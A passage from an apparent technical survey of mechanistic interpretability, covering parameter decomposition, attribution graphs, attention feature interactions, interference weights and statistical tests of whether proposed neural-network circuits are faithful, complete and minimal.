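The random numbers prevent two subcomponents whose large effects cancel each other from being mistaken for unimportant ones. Removing both at once would leave the output unchanged, so both would seem dispensable, but removing them separately shows that the output depends on each. Without the random numbers, a decomposition could even contain a separate subcomponent for every text in the training data and still reproduce every output.

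Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that act on features in superposition. In a model with 100 input features, for example, parameter decomposition divided the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that the newer method recovered such mechanisms more accurately and, unlike the older one, didn't shrink the learned weights. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the newer method to transformers and recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model of induction.

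### A language model in ten thousand pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the first full decomposition of a language model, which had four blocks and 67 million parameters and was trained on general text. They left out the embeddings and split the other 24 matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents that the model uses at least occasionally. On average, 205 of these matter at any one token. The main change to the method was an adversary that searches for the subcomponent removals that do the most damage, instead of picking removals at random.

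Many subcomponents in the attention layers span several heads. In the second layer, for instance, a query subcomponent active on forms of the verb "to be" combines with a key subcomponent to detect phrases like "it is". A graph with one node per head would split this mechanism across several nodes.

The subcomponents don't reproduce the model perfectly. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only those with an importance above zero, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached with about 12% of its training compute. A persistent adversary can also ruin the output by removing subcomponents that are supposedly unimportant. They would like more resistance to the adversary, but they don't think complete resistance is the right goal, because it can exploit random interference even when a decomposition is good.

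They then traced circuits for single predictions. Given "The princess lost", the full model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The smallest circuit they found has six subcomponents in two paths. One path uses the value and output matrices of the last attention layer to carry the information that a princess is female from the token "princess" to the token "lost". The other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing everything else raises the probability of "her" to 0.895.

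These six subcomponents don't fully explain the prediction, because the circuit fails when the adversary may put some of the removed subcomponents back. In the worst case the adversary found, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the word but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. A circuit trained to withstand the adversary has 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability can fall to 0.443. The corresponding circuit for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also in the 150-subcomponent circuit at the same positions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are also too small, because most researchers remove everything outside the circuit at once.

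A subcomponent connects a direction in a matrix's input with a direction in its output. Under the 2020 definition this would be an edge between two features, but in these circuits it is a node, and a researcher has to calculate the edges. The fixed part of an edge through the residual stream is again a virtual weight, the dot product of the earlier subcomponent's *u* and the later one's *v*. Bushnaq and colleagues instead estimated the edges from gradients, separately for each prompt. The circuits of sparse models are therefore closer to those in vision networks, but parameter decomposition has the practical advantage of working on models that weren't designed to be readable.

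### Larger models

In an online post about their paper *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers wrote that the approach was more or less ready for models that people care about. So far, work on larger models has relaxed some of the original requirements. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed only the parts of a 12-block model that process chosen texts, and left everything else in one large remainder. The texts were two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition produced 248 subcomponents. Swapping the output directions within two pairs of these made the model complete each line with the other abbreviation, and hardly changed its predictions on most other text. This is strong evidence that the method found where the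 model stores the two associations, though short memorized phrases are an easy case.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied parameter decomposition to larger models. Their method learns a sparse autoencoder of the residual stream together with the pieces of a weight matrix, and each autoencoder feature switches one piece on or off. The pieces only have to reproduce the matrix's own output. They dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the model tolerate arbitrary removals, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. They decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small, which has roughly twice as many parameters as the four-block model, but only one matrix each in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B.

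Cao and colleagues tested whether the pieces had a recognizable meaning by showing a language model four passages that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asking it to find the odd one out. On the Qwen matrix, the model was right 57% of the time with their pieces and 22% with those from the adversarial method, where guessing would give 20%. However, it scored 60% with an ordinary transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their approach. At this size, then, parameter decomposition has lost most of what distinguished it from learned features.

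In GPT-2 Small, the method found pieces inside several heads of the indirect-object circuit. Removing one query piece and one key piece from an S-inhibition head largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. Other pieces were too coarse to explain the circuit fully. In an induction head, for example, one key piece is active on any token that follows a name, but the circuit depends on identifying the one after "John".

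## Computing the edges between features across blocks

An ordinary transformer stores no weight between a feature in one block and a feature in a later one. A researcher can calculate one for two transcoder features at the same token by taking the dot product of two vectors. But most predictions depend on several tokens, and signals pass between tokens only through attention heads, so the edges must also include these routes.

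### An edge as a sum of paths

Take a feature *s* at position *j*, which has activation *a*ₛ and adds the vector *d*ₛ to the residual stream. A second feature, *t*, is in a later block at position *i* and has the encoder vector *e*ₜ. Leaving aside layer normalization, the edge from *s* to *t* is

*a*ₛ (*d*ₛ·*e*ₜ + Σₕ *A*ʰᵢⱼ *e*ₜ·*W*ʰ_OV *d*ₛ + …)

The first term is the direct path, which exists only if both features are at the same token. The second term has one entry for each head between the two features. Each head multiplies *d*ₛ by its OV matrix and scales the result by the attention from position *i* to position *j*. The dots stand for chains of two or more heads.

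Suppose both features are at the same token, the earlier one has an activation of 3, and the direct virtual weight is 0.5. The direct path then contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A head between them gives 80% of its attention to this same token, and the virtual weight through its OV matrix is 0.25, so this path contributes 3 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6. The edge is 2.1. On other texts the same two features can have quite different edges:

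| Situation | Direct path | Path through the head | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| The earlier feature's activation is 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The head's attention is 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| The earlier feature is at a previous token, which gets the 0.8 | none | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the weights 0.5 and 0.25 are the same in every row.

Real models have far too many paths to list. If six attention layers with 12 heads each lie between two features, the signal can stay in the stream or pass through any one of the heads at each layer. That gives 13⁶ paths, or about 4.8 million, without counting the different tokens the signal could pass through. Ameisen and colleagues compute the sum over all these paths with one backward pass per target feature. They block the pass from going through MLP layers, because a path through an MLP layer appears in the graph as two edges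 with a feature between them.

The calculation works because it holds the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalization at the values the model computed for the text. Everything between two features is then linear, and a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its value before the activation function.

This also limits what an edge can mean, because the edge accounts for what the head moves from a token but not for why the head attends to that token. In the example, an edge of 2.1 suggests that the later feature's input would fall by 2.1 if the earlier feature were absent. But the earlier feature may also be the reason the head attends to this token. If so, the head would attend elsewhere without it and bring back something different, so the true change could be larger or smaller than 2.1.

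### Building an attribution graph

Circuit tracing, the method of Ameisen and colleagues, uses these edges to draw a graph of how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. It starts from a replacement model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLP neurons. Each feature can contribute to several later layers, so its edge to a target sums its contributions to all the layers before that target.

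Because the replacement model's output differs from the original's too often, Ameisen and colleagues build a local version of it for each prompt. This version uses the original's attention patterns and normalization divisors, and an error node at every token and layer corrects the transcoder's error, so the output matches the original's exactly. They compare the local version to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can be far off elsewhere. The error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

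The other nodes are the token embeddings, the active features and the logits of likely outputs. With around a hundred features active at each token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. For every node, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of its incoming edges and convert them into shares that add up to one. Suppose our later feature has incoming edges of 2.1, 1.4 and −0.7. The first then has a share of 2.1/4.2 = 0.5. If the later feature has a share of 0.4 in the logit of the answer, the earlier one has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 along this path. Its total influence is the sum over all paths to the logit. If *S* is the matrix of shares, the influences between all pairs of nodes are

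*S* + *S*² + *S*³ + … = (*I* − *S*)⁻¹ − *I*

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Influence is measured without regard to sign, so the method keeps features that inhibit the answer as well as those that promote it, and it can rank two paths as important even if they cancel each other out.

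How far to prune is a matter of judgement. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. On one prompt with an invented acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default for this prompt), and 0.58 with 27.

Finally, Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand into "supernodes". One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalization. They form one group because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The simplified graph has a path from each of the last three words to a feature for its initial, and from there to "DAG". "National"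 has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it works mainly by changing attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

### Checking the edges

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues change the activations of a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with those predicted from the graph. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "Digital" features weakened the features for saying "D", as predicted.

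Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed, because if the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the same linear calculation that produced the edge. Tests of indirect effects, in which changing one feature should alter a second and, through it, a third, are more informative. When the researchers removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts, the graph's influence between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. The agreement is good but imperfect, and it gets worse with distance. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original respond in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compound over later layers.

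Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's answer. Setting a feature to zero should be enough if the graph contains the whole mechanism, so these cases suggest that other parts of the model had some of the same effects as those features.

### From Dallas to Austin

A well-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized the connection between the two cities, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

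In one path through the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". In another, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, which also activate the "Austin" features. The graph also has a shortcut that doesn't go through Texas.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they ran any interventions. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals but left the Texas features almost unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

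They also replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features where the Texas features had been. They then suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than inhibition alone, because damaging a model can change its answer in many ways, but the swap would be expected to produce the new state's capital only if the state features were a real intermediate step. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed larger activations.

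Another of their graphs shows how an edge can connect distant tokens. The model was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break and had edges to the features that produced "rabbit" at the end. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at different tokens. Only the change at the line break affected the final word, as the graph predicted. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they tried.

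### Where circuit tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. One cause of failure is that error nodes can hide where a path starts.

A graph normally includes only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that failed to activate. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out why those "can't answer" features were inactive. With 30 million features, nobody can check all the inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with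 one about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

Graphs of similar prompts are also hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore describe the same mechanism without sharing the relevant nodes, and a person has to group the features to see that the mechanism is the same.

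The most serious gap in attribution graphs is that they don't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction, but not how the model finds that token. The 2021 analysis of induction heads could explain this in a much smaller model, so in this respect the newer method is worse.

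A fair test of circuit tracing therefore needs a task for which MLP layers do most of the computation. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and chose the task of naming a year later than a given one for this reason. Earlier researchers had already traced that circuit, so the graphs could be checked against it. Others can now build such graphs with *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open library connected to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

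### Edges from gradients

Transcoders are not essential for drawing edges between features. A year before circuit tracing, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which describe activations rather than the computation between them. In this approach, an edge from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* is an estimate of how much *u* affects a chosen result *m* by way of *d*:

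(∂*m*/∂*d*) (∂*d*/∂*u*) (*u* − *u*′)

The three factors are how much the result depends on *d*, how much *d* depends on *u*, and how far *u* is from a comparison value *u*′. The second factor is computed through the model's own MLP neurons, so it changes with the text, unlike a transcoder's direct weight.

Marks and colleagues traced circuits for whole tasks, including subject-verb agreement, a classifier, and thousands of ordinary predictions with no single right answer. They also used the circuits to edit the classifier. People picked out the features unrelated to the intended task, and removing these made the classifier rely less on irrelevant cues. The same procedure worked significantly less well with neurons, even though the comparison favoured them. This is some evidence that people can judge features more easily than neurons, but it doesn't show that circuits made of features are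 smaller. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues later needed no more neurons than features.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

An attention head's score depends on the stream at two positions, so explaining it takes pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the stream at each position as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. If feature *f* at the query position has activation *a*_f and direction *v*_f, and feature *g* at the key position has *a*_g and *v*_g, the pair contributes

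*a*_f *a*_g (*v*_fᵀ *W*_QK *v*_g)

to the score. With activations of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.4 between them, the contribution is 2.4. It disappears entirely if either feature is absent. These contributions, together with the terms for the bias and the error, add up to the head's score. But if 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens, so the researchers rank them and look at the largest.

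They also have to know which heads are worth explaining. With millions of routes between two distant features, it isn't practical to calculate each head's part in an edge. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by fitting an autoencoder to the stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge can pass through a chain of heads. One head's contribution to an edge is then

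*a*ₛ *a*ₜ (*v*ₜᵀ *W*_OV *v*ₛ) *A*ᵢⱼ

where *s* is the earlier feature and *t* the later one. The price is that edges through MLP layers are gradients again, as in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

Olah (2025), in *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features*, describes what such pairs should look like in simple heads. For any feature X, he defines prev(X), which means that X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which makes the model produce X:

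| Head | What it moves | Where it attends |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Turns X into prev(X) | One token back |
| Induction head | Turns X into say(X) | From X to a token with prev(X) |

This also explains why the 2021 eigenvalue tests worked. In a table with the features X along one side and say(X) along the other, a copying head's large positive entries should lie on the diagonal, and a matrix of that form has positive eigenvalues. The embeddings and unembeddings that Elhage and colleagues used were stand-ins for the simplest of these features.

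In the Aunt Sally example, Olah's scheme predicts that one head marks "Sally" with prev(Aunt), and a later head matches the second "Aunt" with that mark. Kamath and colleagues found a less exact version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which matched categories as well as particular words on this prompt. The heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The earlier heads that had marked "Sally" matched first names with the titles that precede them, such as "Aunt" and "Mr." When the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the chosen heads' key computation, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required changing 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small.

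When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose "(B) 1945". The old attribution graph traced this answer back to the letter B but didn't show why the model chose it. The pairs showed that the relevant heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context requires a choice. Moving this feature to another option made the model choose that option. It remained unclear where the feature came from, because error nodes blocked the paths from the question.

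In another case, the model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The pairs showed two sets of heads comparing the colour word directly with "banana", whereas the researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. In one set, "yellow" and "banana" raise the attention score and "red" and "banana" lower it. The other set does the opposite. The heads' outputs then lead to a yes or a no. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries alone changed the answer from yes to no. Some of the same heads also distinguished right from wrong sums. An ordinary attribution graph would show nearly the same inputs from "banana" for both colour questions, since the difference lies in which heads carry them.

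Softmax turns attention scores into an attention pattern by normalizing them across positions, so a head may attend to one token only because the scores of all the others are low. Researchers have to look for such cases by hand. A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, significant evidence that attention features are in superposition across heads, so that several heads share one behaviour and each head contributes to several. They also found that where information moves and what information moves are linked, which makes it less natural to analyze the QK and OV circuits separately.

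### One prompt or every prompt

An attribution graph describes only one text, whereas the curve circuit holds for every image. Ameisen and colleagues regard edges that hold for all inputs as the ultimate goal of circuit research and say their own graphs fall short of it.

The fixed part of their edges is a virtual weight, the dot product of the target feature's encoder vector with the sum of everything the source feature adds to the residual stream before the target's layer. They could interpret these weights directly in one narrow area, the addition of two-digit numbers. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 take input from a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and from another for numbers that end in 7 and 8.

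The intermediate features are necessary. Suppose a feature should fire whenever two digits add up to 5, and its input is a number *g*(*x*) for the first digit plus a number *h*(*y*) for the second. It must fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The inputs for the first two sums add up to *g*(1) + *g*(2) + *h*(3) + *h*(4), and so do the inputs for the last two. If both of the first two inputs are above the feature's threshold, at least one of the last two must be as well. The model therefore needs a layer of features for particular pairs of digits before it can have a feature for their sum.

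Outside such narrow areas, the virtual weights are much harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of its strongest connections were with unrelated features. These are probably interference weights, which exist only because the features' directions overlap. In their note on such weights, Olah and colleagues treat the network with five features in two dimensions as a very simple circuit, in which each feature should connect only to itself. The weights between features are the entries of *W*ᵀ*W*. For the pentagon, five of them are 1, ten are 0.31 and ten are −0.81. The five weights of 1 are the only useful ones, but half of the other 20 are nearly as large in magnitude.

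In this network, we could still separate real weights from interference weights by size. Olah and colleagues built a second network, with a more complicated circuit, in which the sizes overlap. They consider defining an interference weight either as the gap between the weight we observe and the one an uncompressed network would have, or as any weight whose removal doesn't make the model worse. Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every pair among millions of features. Olah and colleagues write that they studied attribution graphs largely to avoid this problem, since a connection between two features has no effect on a prompt where the first is inactive.

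A remedy that takes less computation is to check which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by the average of *a*ₛ*a*ₜ over a large body of text, divided by the average of *a*ₜ. This removed many of the odd connections of the game feature. But the ranking then depends heavily on which features occur together, and it places some tiny weights near the top. The method also misses inhibition, because if one feature reliably prevents another from firing, the two are never active together and the inhibitory weight between them is discarded.

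*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives the first direct evidence of interference in a trained transformer. The model has one block and 2.9 million parameters, which expand to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN", which occurs in words like "ACETYLCHOLINE", promotes "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, this connection can only make the model's predictions worse, but other parts of the model outweigh it.

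The researchers then estimated how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the smallest effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The remaining 30% is still about 99 million weights, some 34 times the number of parameters in the model. Even without interference, that is far too many for anyone to read as a circuit. The researchers think better features would help more than a better filter.

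### The same architecture with images

Circuits in language models differ from those in InceptionV1 because both the architecture and the data are different. A vision transformer helps separate the two causes because it has the same parts as a language model but processes patches of an image as tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies three vision transformers, for which people annotated about 6,600 sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream, 200 per layer.

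Many of these features also appear in convolutional networks. Early layers have features for colours, lines and edges, and later ones have features for objects and their parts. One model's second layer has curve detectors that each respond most strongly to a particular angle and together cover all angles, as in InceptionV1. The circuit for one of the later curve detectors also follows the same steps as in InceptionV1, combining contrasts between colours into lines, lines into simple curves, and lines and curves into a more complex curve. A residual stream and attention heads evidently don't prevent a network from learning a circuit like the one in a convolutional network. What the features represent and the order in which the model combines them seem to depend mostly on the data.

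Other findings reflect the transformer architecture. The models have features for positions in the image, as language models do for positions in text, and these come from the way a transformer encodes position. One early feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner lies within a single patch. A convolution would not miss corners that cross these boundaries, because it slides its window across the image.

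The edges are also those of a transformer. The researchers estimated them with gradients, separately for each image, because hundreds of patches would make a full graph unmanageable. They then averaged each feature over all the patches, which cut the computation about 200-fold and left graphs small enough to read. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the graph has features for green in the early layers, for round shapes from layer 6, and for this variety of apple from layer 9.

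However, the average discards the arrangement of the parts, which the arc of weights in InceptionV1 shows. The vision transformer's graph shows that line features contribute to a curve feature, but not where in the image the lines must be or which heads combine them. The researchers acknowledge that their graphs only indirectly capture what the attention and MLP layers do.

The graphs were still accurate enough to be useful. One showed that the model's feature for freight cars depended partly on graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in the training photographs. The researchers removed one misleading feature for each of seven classes known to have this kind of problem. The model's score for distinguishing real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy fell by just 0.1 percentage points.

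They also compared circuits of features with circuits of neurons, using a faithfulness score averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Model | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on labelled images | 61% | 94% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 43% | 85% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 32% | 82% |

The "neurons" here appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, which are poor nodes in any transformer, so the result is weak evidence against using MLP neurons as nodes. The scores also depended on how the edges were calculated. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and before the researchers corrected for this, the first model scored only 26% with neurons and 74% with features.

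Learned features can also be useful in a convolutional network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that had not been apparent from single neurons and that fill gaps in the orientations covered by the known detectors. If these features are real, even the curve circuit, the standard example of a circuit made of neurons, has some nodes that are directions across several neurons.

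## Testing whether a proposed circuit is the right one

The most demanding test of the curve circuit was to set its weights by hand and check that the artificial neurons behaved like the originals. Few language-model circuits are complete enough for this test. Many leave whole layers in place without explaining them, and a circuit of neurons can have a hundred edges per node. So researchers usually judge a circuit by ablation. They choose a task, remove everything outside the circuit, and check whether the model can still do the task.

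Both standards can mislead. The weights of the car circuit were real, but Cammarata now thinks that he and Olah misinterpreted them. Ablation can show that certain parts are enough for a task, but not how they do it. For example, the indirect-object circuit scored well even on sentences where the algorithm researchers attributed to it was wrong.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the indirect-object circuit by three criteria. *F*(*C*) is the average task score when only the parts in *C* run normally, *M* is the whole model, and *C*∖*K* is *C* without the parts in *K*.

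- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every subset *K* of the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond in the same way to the same damage.
- Minimality: for every part *v* of the circuit, there is some set *K* of other parts for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large. Each part should matter in at least one situation.

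The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 87% of that, so the first quantity was about 0.46.

A small example shows why faithfulness alone isn't enough. Suppose a model has four heads, and its score is the sum of what they add. Head A adds 3 and head C adds 1. Head B is a backup that adds 3 if A is removed and nothing otherwise. Head D never adds anything. A removed head contributes zero.

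| Heads left running | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (the whole model) | 4 |
| A, C | 4 |
| B, C | 4 |
| B, C, D | 4 |
| C | 1 |

The circuit {A, C} is perfectly faithful but not complete. If we remove A, the circuit's score falls to 1, while the model's stays at 4 because B takes over. Adding B makes the circuit complete. B also meets the minimality criterion, which requires that removing a component change the score in at least some cases where other components are missing. Removing B from {A, B, C} changes nothing, but once A is gone, removing B lowers the score from 4 to 1. D fails the criterion because removing it makes no difference, whatever else is missing.

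Completeness is hard to check because a circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Researchers therefore have to search for the subsets most likely to show that the circuit is incomplete.

The average can also hide errors. Suppose the model scores 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit scores 2 on one and 6 on the other. The circuit is perfect by the first formula because the averages are equal. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues instead compare the circuit with the model on each example and average the absolute differences, which gives an error of 2 here.

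### What replaces the missing parts

All these scores depend on what a researcher substitutes for the activations of the parts outside the circuit. Zero ablation replaces them with zero, and mean ablation replaces them with their average over many texts. A third method replaces them with the activations from a swapped input, which has a few important words changed. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a task where a model has to choose a year later than a given one. The original text is "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the swapped text has 1901 in place of 1973. The new activations still contain the information that the subject is a war and that a year comes next, but no longer contain the 73.

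The three methods can give very different scores for the same circuit. Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes ReLU(*x* + *h* − 4). The signal *x* comes from other parts of the circuit and equals 2 on this text. The signal *h* comes from a head outside the circuit that detects sentences about dates. The value of *h* is 5 on both this text and the swapped one, and it averages 4 over the whole set of texts.

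| Treatment of the outside head | *h* | Neuron's output | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5 | 3 | 100% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Swapped input | 5 | 3 | 100% |

Zero ablation tests whether the circuit supplies everything the task needs, including background that all such sentences share, while swapping the input tests only whether it explains the difference between two texts. A researcher may want to know either, but a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also reports the method. With zero ablation, a part's output may also never be near zero in normal use, so the damage may come from giving later layers an input unlike any they had in training.

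Swapping the input avoids that problem, but the result then depends on which words are chosen. The researchers who found a circuit for Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function's arguments, replaced the word "param" with "arg", expecting the change to be harmless. The result confused them until they realised that the model treats "param" specially.

Zero ablation can also inflate a score that is a ratio. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, and replacing one layer with an approximation raises it to 3.5. If zeroing the layer raises the loss to 10, the approximation recovers 6.5 of the 7 points, or 93%. If replacing the layer's output with its average raises the loss only to 5, the same approximation recovers 1.5 of the 2 points, or 75%. In a discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Leo Gao called scores with a zero baseline misleadingly large for this reason. He was writing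 about sparse autoencoders, but the same arithmetic applies to circuits.

It also matters whether the replacement damages a working model or restores a damaged one. Olah and colleagues found circuits in vision networks that combine features by simple logic, such as AND and OR. In a transformer, if a result needs two heads together (AND), damaging either one shows that it matters, but restoring only one has no effect. If either head is enough (OR), restoring one recovers the result, but damaging only one has no effect. A researcher who tests in only one direction can therefore miss one of these two kinds of circuit.

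### Six published circuits under test

A faithfulness score has no natural passing threshold, even after the ablation method is chosen. In 2024, Shi and colleagues tried to set one with statistical tests. They applied the tests to six circuits whose nodes were attention heads and MLP layers. Two were synthetic circuits built into a model by hand, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers: the induction, indirect-object, later-year and docstring circuits.

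Three strict tests describe an ideal circuit:

1. Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each have about an even chance of doing better than the other on a given example. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit has to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
2. Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an example should have no statistical relation to how well the full model does on it. Any relation means that the rest still contains information relevant to the task.
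3. Minimality: removing any edge should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does. To find out how much an irrelevant edge changes it, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges.

Shi and colleagues found that the synthetic circuits behaved as ideal circuits should, but none of the four discovered circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed two, and the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. In two of the circuits, they could remove 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

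They also compared the circuits with random ones, a much easier standard, and concluded that the discovered circuits are far from random. Together, the results suggest that researchers had found parts of the network that matter for each task but had not identified exactly which parts belong to each circuit.

Each strict test assumes that the circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit is more likely to pass when there are few examples. The equivalence test also counts wins regardless of their size. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every example fails because it wins 0% of the time, while one that is far too high on half of the examples and far too low on the other half passes.

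A circuit can be minimal, in that every edge contributes something, and still lack much of what the model uses. The docstring circuit is an example. It comes from a model with four attention layers and no MLP layers, which correctly predicts the next argument name in a docstring about 75% of the time. Researchers studying the model were quite certain that it used at least two methods, such as matching the order of the arguments in the function's definition and counting lines. They changed the task so that only the first method would work, and traced the circuit for that method. Even then, the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance.

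### When several circuits pass

In the example with four heads, {A, C} and {B, C} are both perfectly faithful, and neither contains an unnecessary head. One contains the head that normally performs the task and the other contains its backup, but a test that only compares the circuits' scores with the model's can't show which is which. Both circuits fail the completeness test, because removing A from the first or B from the second lowers the circuit's score to 1, while removing the same head from the model leaves its score at 4. To find out whether the model normally uses A or B, a researcher needs other evidence, such as whether B is active in the undamaged model.

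Statisticians would say that the circuit is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one answer. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that this helps explain why findings in the field are so often false, variable or limited to the original examples. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

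If a researcher tests each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,600 will appear to matter by chance even if none does. Shi and colleagues correct for this in their minimality test by dividing the 5% by the number of edges they test.

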